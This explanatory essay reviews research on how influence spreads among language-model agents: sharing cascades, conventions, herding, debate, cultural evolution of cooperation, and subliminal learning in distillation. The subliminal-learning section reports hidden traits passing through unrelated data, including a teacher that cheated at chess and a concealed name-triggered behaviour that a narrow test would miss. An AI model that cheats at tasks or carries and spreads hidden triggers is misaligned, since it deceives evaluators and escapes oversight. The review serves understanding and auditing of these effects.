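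Training could change these results. Many current groups of models work together by following instructions in their prompts. Anthropic's early orchestrators sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question. In one case, because the instructions were vague, one agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Epoch AI expects developers to replace hand-written roles with training, so that models learn when to start copies of themselves and how to divide the work.

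Training agents to work together would probably help most where groups now waste effort or fail to share what they know. Agents would still use some of their budget to read each other's messages, and training will also make single agents better at using long contexts. A fair test would give both approaches the same amount of training and the same budget afterwards. The studies by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues did not run such a test, because they compared ways of arranging models that developers had already trained.

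### Efficiency today and the form of advanced AI

Even if single agents clearly did better at the same cost, advanced AI might still consist of several agents, because customers also pay for speed and better results. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the single agent's thinking limit from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens increased its accuracy only from 0.421 to 0.426, so a customer with a larger budget would have to spend it another way. Searching in parallel reduced the time for some of Anthropic's complex questions by up to 90%. Many companies would pay for several agents to get that speed, even if one agent could eventually find the same answers for less.

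The comparison with voting is also weaker evidence about the number of agents than it seems. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a vote among 20 runs as a single-agent method because no run reads another's output. Kim and colleagues' definition would make the same 20 runs an independent group, which is a type of multi-agent system. So when voting beats debate, that is evidence against the messages in that debate, but not against using many copies of a model.

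These tests also give every agent the same owner and the same task, so they don't show whether rival firms will each run their own agents. That depends on ownership and trust. Within one firm, a group could be very efficient and still act as one agent. If a developer trains a thousand instances together and rewards only their joint result, the training pushes them to share information and stop undoing each other's work. Better teamwork would make large groups more attractive, and would also make their choices more like those of a unified agent.

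## How influence passes through messages

An agent that reads a message may act on it. When the orchestrator tells worker 12 in the billing project that worker 700 now writes dates in the European order, worker 12's weights stay the same but its context changes, and it may switch too. If it does, the next worker hears of two workers who write dates that way. This could start a cascade, a chain of adoptions in which each adopter makes further adoptions more likely. How far a cascade spreads depends on how each agent responds to its contacts and on which agents are in contact.

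### Why small differences decide what spreads

An agent's response function gives the probability that it adopts something, given how many of its contacts already have. In simple contagion, each of those contacts is a separate chance to adopt. If one contact persuades an agent 10% of the time, two persuade it 19% of the time and three 27%. In threshold, or complex, contagion, an agent needs reinforcement from several contacts. It might not adopt when one contact has, but sometimes adopt when two have and nearly always when three have.

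Simple and threshold contagions spread best on different networks. A simple contagion can pass between distant groups through a single link. A threshold contagion usually stops at such a link, because the agent at the far end hears from only one adopter. It spreads more easily in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are often connected to each other and can reinforce the same message.

Thresholds can also create a tipping point. Consider a large random network in which every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have shared it. A fraction s of the agents, the seeds, share it at the start. Let q be the probability that the agent at the other end of a link ends up sharing because it is a seed or because of its three other contacts. It needs at least two of those three to share, so

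q = s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³).

The cascade stops at the smallest q that solves this equation. If 10% of agents are seeds, q is about 0.17 and the post reaches 22% of the network. If 12% are seeds, the only solution is q = 1 and every agent shares the post. The tipping point is one-ninth, or about 11.1%, and individual agents are the same above and below it.

### How a model responds to its contacts

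Researchers can put a language model in the same situation hundreds of times to measure its response function, which they can rarely do with a person. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it that m of the k peers the user follows supported the post, and asked it to answer yes or no on whether to share it. They repeated each combination of m and k 200 times, for values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts.

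The model doesn't respond only to the fraction of sharers. It shared at most 1% of the time when 2 out of 10 had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. The point where it becomes more likely than not to share shows that it doesn't respond only to the number of sharers either.

| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
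|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

As an agent gains contacts, more of them must share a post before the agent does, but they can make up a smaller fraction of its contacts. One plausible explanation is that the model treats twenty endorsements as stronger evidence than two, but doesn't give proportionally more weight to the eighty contacts who haven't shared the post. The experiment can't confirm this because it measured only the model's answers. Evidence about people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study in which the fraction of contacts that Skype users needed did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, and others in which well-connected Twitter users were less likely to pass on any given message.

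The content of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, it shared the posts on migration and on defunding the police at most 23% of the time.

An agent may also get several chances to share. In the simulations, an agent that declined considered the post again whenever another contact shared it. Its probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

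F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)),

where f is the measured response to a single question. An agent that would share 5% of the time after one sharer, 15% after two and 30% after three has a 43% chance of having shared by the third. A platform that keeps showing people the same post can thus spread it widely even if each showing persuades few of them.

### Whether tests of one agent predict a population

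Baumann and Starnini then ran cascades among 1,000 agents, querying the model afresh for each decision. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, between 5.6% and 14.7% of agents had to be seeds for a post to reach half the population, depending on the post. On networks with contacts spread more evenly, averaging five per agent, the range was 5.9% to 20.6%. On sparse networks averaging two contacts per agent, the gun-rights post reached half the agents when only about 3% were seeds, because one sharing contact was so often enough to make an agent share it. The reach of the other three posts on these sparse networks grew gradually with the number of seeds, without a tipping point.

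The researchers could predict these results closely from the single-agent measurements. They used the same kind of equation as in the four-contact example, but replaced the fixed threshold with the measured responses and averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. They could then predict a cascade on another network without querying the model again, as long as they had measured responses for every number of contacts that occurred there.

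This success is not very surprising, because the agents knew only the post, m and k, and remembered nothing. Replacing each one with a suitably weighted coin toss should therefore hardly change the outcome. The failures of simpler predictions are more informative. When the researchers averaged the response over different numbers of contacts, they wrongly predicted that posts would spread widely through the hub networks from almost no seeds. Agents with ten or more contacts made up only 11% of those networks but supplied 94% of the weight in the average, and they were the easiest to persuade at a given fraction. On the sparse network, the same average failed to predict the gun-rights cascade.

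No standard correction fixes this, because the estimates were too high for some posts and too low for another. An agent tested in a group of ten may therefore behave differently with a hundred contacts. The findings come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The agents had no memory, didn't know who had shared the post and read no arguments for it. An agent that remembers declining a post might decline again to be consistent, and multiplying separate probabilities would then give the wrong answer. Even without such complications, the post on defunding the police spread slightly earlier than the measured response to it predicted.

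The same network can produce different outcomes when the agents run a different model. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship stays the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. Agents running Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreement on every network that linked the two camps. Agents running Gemma 3 4B barely moved on any network until the researchers also told them what their neighbours thought.

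With the same information, agreement became the most common view in a group of Llama agents where only 10% had agreed at the start, unless the network separated agents with different views. As far as anyone knows, the minority had no better arguments. The model may have been more inclined to agree than to disagree, a tendency that earlier work on language models had also reported.

### Beliefs that outlast their support

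An agent that accepts a claim may go on using it, whereas sharing a post is a single act. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how many of ten peers had to accept a claim before a model did. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston, which the model couldn't check and had no moral reason to favour. The researchers could make a forecast less plausible by changing the predicted temperature.

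The response was S-shaped. The first few endorsements had little effect, the next few changed the model's answer quickly, and further ones added little. Mistral 7B, one of the two models, was as likely as not to adopt a plausible temperature when 2.1 peers endorsed it, a borderline one at 5.2 peers, and an implausible one at 9.9. The fractions come from interpolating between whole numbers of peers. The source of the endorsements also mattered, as the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, accepted a plausible forecast from 3 expert peers but needed 9.4 unreliable ones.

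The model needed more endorsements to accept a claim that conflicted with its prior beliefs. It accepted 22°C fairly readily in normal weather, but needed many more endorsements when the prompt told it to expect a heatwave or a cold snap. In a second set of tests, on commuting times, telling the model that the roads were gridlocked made it quicker to accept a long journey and slower to accept a short one.

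A careful reasoner could respond in much the same way. By Bayes' rule, if each endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true, a claim that starts at 20% needs two endorsements to reach 50%, while one that starts at 1% needs between six and seven. But this calculation treats each endorsement as independent evidence. If nine of the ten peers accepted the forecast because the first one did, as happens in a cascade, their endorsements add no evidence beyond the first, yet the prompt looks the same as it would if all ten had checked.

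Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that plausibility, source and the agent's disposition all act through one quantity, how well a claim fits what the model already believes. A single pattern explained 98% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The analysis compared only three levels of plausibility, so it could have found at most three patterns. Some dispositions also made the model accept nearly everything or nothing, and those extremes would dominate any pattern.

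In the next experiment, 30 agents on a network influenced each other. The same claim, if it was near the tipping point, took over in some runs and died out in others. On average, such claims reached 67% of the agents on clustered networks and 43% on more random networks with the same number of links, a difference expected of threshold contagion.

The researchers also tested whether a belief lasts after its original support is removed. They added permanent believers, who never changed their minds, until the claim took over, and then gradually removed them. The ordinary agents could abandon the claim at any step, but they all kept accepting it, even after the last permanent believer was gone. The difference in acceptance between adding and removing believers was largest for implausible claims, which needed the most permanent believers to become established.

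A belief can be harder to remove from a group of agents than to prevent if agents need more support to take it up than to keep it. Suppose an agent takes up a claim if at least six of its ten peers hold it and gives it up only if fewer than two do. When four in ten hold the claim, no agent changes its mind. A group with no believers takes up the claim only if something raises support from zero to six in ten, so keeping support below six prevents the belief from taking hold. Once every agent holds the claim, removing it takes a larger shift, from ten in ten to below two.

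However, the experiment only withdrew support and didn't supply contrary evidence. A consensus about tomorrow's temperature might collapse once the temperature is measured. The persona prompt also told agents to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, unless it was clearly false, which is close to telling them to have a threshold. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no such instruction and still tended to wait for several contacts, so the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, but it could have made the thresholds sharper and the beliefs more persistent.

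Developers could make agents harder to persuade. But agents with a sceptical persona never accepted the forecasts, even plausible ones that every peer had accepted. A developer who made all the billing workers this sceptical would therefore lose much of the benefit of letting them communicate.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents also spread conventions, which are neither true nor false. The billing workers, for example, need one date format, and either would do. Researchers study such conventions with naming games, in which pairs of agents repeatedly meet, choose a name for the same thing and remember what they have recently heard. By chance, one name becomes slightly more common. Agents then hear and use it more often, until nearly all of them use it, though no agent led the group or counted votes.

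*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of language-model agents form conventions in this way. A name can win even if no agent prefers it. But some names won more often than chance would explain, even when agents showed no preference on their first choice. This bias appeared only after the agents had built up different memories of earlier meetings. For example, a model with no history might choose two names equally often, but choose the first 60% of the time after hearing each once. Testing fresh copies of the model would never reveal this bias, yet over thousands of meetings it could determine which name wins.

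Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority, whose members always use a rival name whatever they hear, can overturn an established convention. Suppose a fraction s of the agents are committed, and every other agent uses whichever name it heard most in its last three meetings. If q is the chance that the next name an agent hears is the rival one, then q again equals s + (1 − s)(3q² − 2q³). The tipping point is one-ninth, so a minority of 10% fails to change the convention, while one of 12% eventually brings everybody over. Real AI models respond differently to the names they hear, so their tipping points will differ. Baumann and Starnini cite work in which far fewer committed agents were enough when they sat at the hubs of a network.

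### Which agents sway a group

Agents can have more influence than others without being fully committed. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a naming game among 24 agents, eight each from a strong, a medium and a weak model in the same family. Each model was assigned a meaningless string, such as "fmhja", as its name, and each agent's memory began with 20 copies of its model's string. At each step, one agent said a name and another added it to its memory in place of the oldest entry.

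The strongest model's name won most often in all seven families tested, which included recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. In games with only two models, where each would win half the time by chance, the larger one won 67% of the time for GPT-5, 81% for Claude 5 and 83% for Qwen 3.5. The agents didn't know which model was speaking, and the prompt never asked them to agree, so they weren't deferring to a model they thought was better.

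Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how consistently each model repeats the names in an agent's memory. If that memory is 60% one name and 40% another, a model that repeats names in proportion would give the first name 60% of the time, but a model that amplifies the majority might give it 90% of the time. Agents running on the second model keep giving their original name while other names slowly enter their memories. Agents running on the weaker models become inconsistent sooner, so other agents have less to copy. The researchers suspect that larger models amplify the majority because they are generally better at picking up patterns from their context, though they didn't test this directly.

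They summarise each model's influence as a weight w. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the shares of each name in what the population says, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights of the models that introduced them, the share of name k changes at the rate

dxₖ/dτ = xₖ(wₖxₖ − Σ wⱼxⱼ²),

where τ is time and the sum runs over all the names. A name spreads if its weighted share, wₖxₖ, is above the average. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated weights were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If all three names start with equal shares, the first grows nearly three times as fast as the second and the third declines. In the actual games, the largest model's name won 78% of the time.

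The equation also implies that greater numbers can make up for weaker influence. In a game between only the largest and smallest Gemma models, the smaller model's name should tend to spread if it makes up more than about 58% of what the population says at the start. A developer who mixes one strong orchestrator with many cheap workers might then find that the workers set the conventions. This is a prediction from the fitted weights, because the researchers used equal numbers of each model.

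Influence was much more even between model families. Three models of about the same size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, which is not far from chance. In all these experiments, agents could exchange only single names and any agent could meet any other, so the results don't show whether a stronger model would also win an argument, or win from the edge of a network.

### When narrow attention produces herding

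Whose choice wins hardly matters for conventions, but it matters a great deal when the question has a right answer, because a group can be more accurate than its members only if it uses what many of them know. Suppose each agent starts with an independent estimate of some quantity, and agent i's estimate ends up with weight qᵢ in the group's answer. The effective sample size is 1/(q₁² + … + qₙ²). It is 100 if a hundred agents have equal weights, but only 2 if two of them have half the weight each. In the second case, which is an example of herding, the other 98 agents make the group look well informed without improving its answer.

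Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, relate herding to how many sources each agent takes in. In their model, agent i gives every source j a score sᵢⱼ that combines how much it hears from that source with how well connected the source is. The weight it gives to source j is then

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σ sᵢₖ^(1/β),

where the sum runs over all its sources and β is the width of attention. The table shows the weights for three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

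| Attention width β | Score 0.5 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 (wide) | 34.9% | 33.2% | 31.9% |

If everyone's highest-scoring source is the same agent, narrow attention gives nearly all the weight to that agent and to the one it listens to most. Liu and colleagues prove that once attention is narrow enough, the effective sample size is at most 8, however large the population.

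Wide attention helps, but a group makes full use of its members' estimates only if links run both ways and every agent has the same number of contacts. The billing project is far from this, since the orchestrator has a thousand contacts and each worker has one. If they all kept averaging what they heard, the orchestrator's starting estimate would get half the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 4 out of 1,001. The orchestrator could avoid this by collecting each worker's estimate once, before anyone has heard the others, and averaging those estimates.

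In one experiment, 24 agents each held a different clue to a problem, and the researchers placed a confident agent with the wrong answer at the hub. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In a game of Werewolf, where 16 agents try to identify a hidden enemy, the gain was 61 points when the enemy was at the hub. When the researchers removed the misleading agent, accuracy no longer collapsed at narrow attention widths.

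But the researchers set the width themselves, by having the software show each agent only the peers that made up 90% of its weights. The experiments are therefore about which messages a system delivers, not how narrowly a language model attends to the messages already in its context. Herding also depended on giving extra weight to well-connected agents, and it disappeared in a simpler test when the researchers removed that extra weight.

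Liu and colleagues propose penalising sources that get more than their share of attention. As a source's penalty rises, every reader gives it less weight. With narrow attention, this raised accuracy on the clue problems from 10% to 61% over several rounds, though only from 5% to 18% in the shorter Werewolf games. The same rule would weaken a hub that deserved its influence. In a separate task, where 50 agents had to choose colours that didn't clash with their neighbours', putting the more capable agents at the centre left 10.6 fewer clashes than putting them at the edge.

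### When listening makes agents less accurate

Even without a hub, discussion can turn right answers into wrong ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for when it does more harm than good. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion. Suppose each wrong agent corrects itself with probability a, and each right agent is misled with probability b. The change in accuracy is

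(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b).

Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent has a 0.3 chance of correcting its answer (a) and a right agent has a 0.1 chance of switching to a wrong one (b). The threshold is then 0.75. A group that starts with an accuracy of 0.85 gains 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 from corrections and loses 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 to mistakes, so its accuracy falls to 0.81. A group that starts at 0.60 gains 0.12 and loses 0.06, so its accuracy rises to 0.66. Accuracy falls in the first group, even though wrong agents are three times as likely to switch as right ones, because so few of its agents are wrong. With more rounds, both groups approach 0.75.

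The formula assumes that a and b stay the same however many peers are right. The response functions measured in the other studies make this doubtful, since agents often follow only after several contacts. If each agent instead takes the majority answer of three randomly chosen peers, an accuracy of 0.60 rises to 0.65 and then 0.72, while 0.40 falls to 0.35 and then 0.28. Discussion would then push a group towards agreement on whichever answer was already more common, which would raise accuracy on questions that most agents get right and lower it on the others.

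Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates show signs of this. On the exam questions described earlier, five agents were unanimously wrong 16.4% of the time after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. Someone who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often after a debate. In the puzzles where the shared facts favoured a wrong option, when all five agents had chosen that option, an agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time. This rose to 63% when the researchers replaced the peers' messages with ones from other puzzles.

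An outside check can make discussion safer, even if it is unreliable. Suppose a test accepts every change from a wrong answer to a right one but blocks 90% of changes from right to wrong. The chance that a right agent ends up with a wrong answer falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.97. The group that started at 0.85 now improves to 0.89. Discussion would help that group as long as the test blocked at least about half of the harmful changes. A billing worker could get this protection by running the existing software tests before it accepts a colleague's correction.

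## How traits and strategies are inherited

AI agents can influence one another even if they never run at the same time. A message to an agent working on a billing project stops having any direct effect once that agent's context is gone. But next year's agents may read the project's notes, its best prompts may become templates, and its output may become training data for another model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

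Developers often build a smaller or cheaper model by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning. The traits included a liking for particular animals and a tendency towards harmful behaviour, and the data included number sequences, computer code and written reasoning.

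Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the number experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these continuations without showing it the instruction, then asked it for its favourite animal. A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

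The animal results broadly matched the original ones, and the effect was stronger for politicians. When the teacher's instruction favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Looking for unusual numbers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a simple classifier could barely distinguish an instructed teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

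### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Its outputs on any data then change by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. We can measure how far this change points in the teacher's direction by multiplying the two together:

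δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher. If the teacher took a small step towards liking owls, the student will usually move towards liking owls too, whatever data it imitates, unless the teacher's outputs on that data haven't changed at all. The proof only works if both models share a starting point, because J is then the same for both, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains.

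For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its liking for owls is a + b, and it outputs the number 2a + b. Training a teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its liking rises by 0.2 and its output by 0.3. The student starts with the same zero weights and is trained only to match the teacher's output. A training step that does this raises a by 0.12 and b by 0.06, because the output depends twice as much on a. The student's liking for owls rises by 0.18, nearly as much as the teacher's. In a different model, where the liking for owls was b − a, the same step would lower it by 0.06.

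The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that real training takes many steps, and that the student may stop moving in the teacher's direction if the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. So the theorem explains why traits can pass through unrelated data, but it doesn't predict how strong the transfer will be.

In the original experiments, a liking for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A shared base now seems helpful but not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models, mostly from the Pythia family, and counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

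| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row had far more such runs than expected by chance, but most of the gains between different models were small. The largest gains in Pythia often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

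Student models can learn more from a teacher's probabilities for every possible next word than from its finished text. When students were trained on these probabilities, traits passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 pairs, the student acquired more from the other model than from a teacher built on its own base. This is partly easier to explain than the number experiments, because the probabilities include those for animal names. In a version of the training that used only the most likely words, removing the animal names greatly reduced the effect.

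Tang and colleagues also found that a model that readily passes on traits may not readily acquire them. Teachers built from a very early version of Pythia influenced students built from later versions, but later teachers had almost no effect on the early student. A developer therefore can't establish that the data a model generates are harmless by training another copy of that model on them.

### How general the effect is

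The size of the effect varies a great deal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students, including those of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers, became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. Chess moves passed on traits less strongly than numbers did. The effect was stronger with single digits than with three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected single digits to carry less information.

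In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this variation to the training method. LoRA uses less compute than training all of a model's weights, because it keeps them fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues got a trait to pass when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary, but the result depends heavily on technical choices.

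Researchers also disagree about which features of the data carry the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred about as often as the teacher's first numbers. In Pythia, the random sequences still produced 40–92% of the original effect. In earlier studies of larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect.

A student that doesn't change is poor evidence that its training data are clean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instruction even from data that hardly affected two Llama 3 students. The data still contained the information, so another student or training method might have picked it up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests another way to audit data. When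 Hadley and Gultepe created a trait by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity, the weight changes that the teacher's data would cause in a model correlated with that pattern.

Skills can pass in the same way, and so can more worrying traits, at least between copies of one base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters accurately, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it couldn't win fairly. A student trained on number sequences it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

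They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none with a man's name, so a tester who used only men's names would have missed the behaviour. No student matched its teacher, and one skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, was passed on only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

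### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Text can also change as it passes through a series of agents, even if nobody retrains them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied this with transmission chains of 50 steps, in which each instance of a model worked from the previous instance's text. The researchers ran chains from 20 starting texts with six models. They asked the models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was.

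Small biases at each step can push different texts towards the same form, which researchers call a cultural attractor. Suppose a text's positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and each rewrite moves the score 5% of the way towards 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.4 rises only to −0.35 after one rewrite, which a reader might not notice. After ten rewrites it is at 0, and after 50 it is at 0.52. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.62 after the same 50 rewrites, so the gap between the two texts shrinks from 1.3 to 0.1.

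Perez and colleagues estimate attractors from real chains by fitting the line final value = I + s × initial value. The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the point where the initial and final values are equal, and its strength is 1 − s. In the example, s is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, and I is about 0.554, so the position is 0.6 and the strength is about 0.92.

Chains had stronger attractors when the instructions left more freedom, so texts converged more when models continued them than when they rephrased them. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Testing only one rewrite could also rank models wrongly. When taking inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B produced less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at first, but Llama's chains were much less toxic after nine steps.

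The researchers found an attractor in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fitted line gives an attractor whenever its slope is between −1 and 1, even if the texts are moving towards two different forms. Positivity did split into two groups in the Llama chains. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also allows for texts that cycle, drift apart or wander at random. The models in the telephone experiments are also old, so newer ones may have different attractors.

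A similar process can happen through weights. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a chain of models, each trained on its predecessor's output, in which every generation can amplify the biases of the one before.

In the billing project, a handover note that each new worker rewrites could gradually lose the exceptions that matter most, such as the bank holiday on which payments fail. Giving every worker the original log would prevent errors from accumulating.

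### Strategies passed to later generations

An agent that inherits a strategy may also inherit a way of treating other agents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs. One agent in each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units.

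Agents never meet the same partner twice, so an agent gains from generosity only if others reward it. A donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what that partner's previous partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations.

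Cooperation grew in three of the five populations running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little overall with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined in all five GPT-4o populations. Small differences at the start may have determined which Claude populations became more cooperative. In the three that did, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

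*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, so selfish agents have no stable reason to cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell the agents when the game would end, which makes it harder for them to reason backwards from the last round. The objection still suggests that the successful populations relied partly on the model's existing inclination to cooperate.

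Those models are now two years old. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) had four newer models write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of 12 agents in which successful types multiplied until only one type was left. When aggressive, cooperative and neutral types began in equal numbers, the aggressive type took over in 2–27% of simulations, depending on the model and prompt. Chance alone would have given 33%, so selection worked against aggression. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive and actions sometimes went wrong, the aggressive type took over in 52–77% of simulations, compared with 67% expected by chance, so selection hardly helped the cooperators in that case.

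*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups in which agents imitated whoever earned most. The agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games studied, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. By contrast, *CoopEval* (2026) reports cooperation in 90–100% of outcomes when successful agents multiplied under rules designed to support cooperation, such as contracts.

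These results are consistent if selection favours whatever the rules reward. An agent that gives generously does worse than one that keeps everything, unless other agents or the rules compensate it for what it gives away.

Letting agents punish each other doesn't reliably help. When donors could pay to reduce a partner's resources, Claude populations did better, but Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer. In a later test of more models, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that costly punishment lowered contributions to a common fund in four of nine models, although it raises contributions in human groups.

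### When memory makes agents less cooperative

Agents may also carry forward a record of how others treated them. *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, April 2026) reported on 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, that moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour an agent could see, and whether agents had randomly assigned personalities.

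| Past encounters shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Agents with longer memories more often cited past betrayals and a fear of exploitation when explaining their choices. Their comments about the past were more negative even in the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that personalities made the decline in cooperation steeper because some agents were inclined to defect from the start, which gave the others defections to remember.

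This result comes from one fairly old model, and longer histories don't always have this effect. In the donor game, Claude agents cooperated less when they could see only one past donation instead of a chain of three. A record can help agents find trustworthy partners or give them reasons to retaliate, depending on what it contains and how the model interprets it.

Hishiki's agents kept private records and had no successors. If developers gave such records to replacement agents, or pooled them in a shared memory, a grudge could outlast the agents in the original dispute. A billing worker might reject corrections from worker 700 because of mistakes an earlier worker with the same number made. Attaching a date and model version to each entry would make this less likely.

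### Telling copying, selection and rediscovery apart

A trait may become common because agents copy it from one another, because agents with the trait survive more often, or because each agent arrives at it independently. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing one part of the process at a time.

| Explanation | Why the trait becomes common | Change that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
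| Copying | Later agents receive it from earlier ones | Give them text or data from an unrelated group |
| Selection | Agents that have it leave more successors | Choose successors' parents at random |
| Independent rediscovery | Each agent arrives at it alone | Change the model or the task |

The number experiments involved no selection, and comparing their students with the control students gives strong evidence of copying. Both groups had the same starting model and the same kind of data, so a large, repeatable difference between them must come from the teacher.

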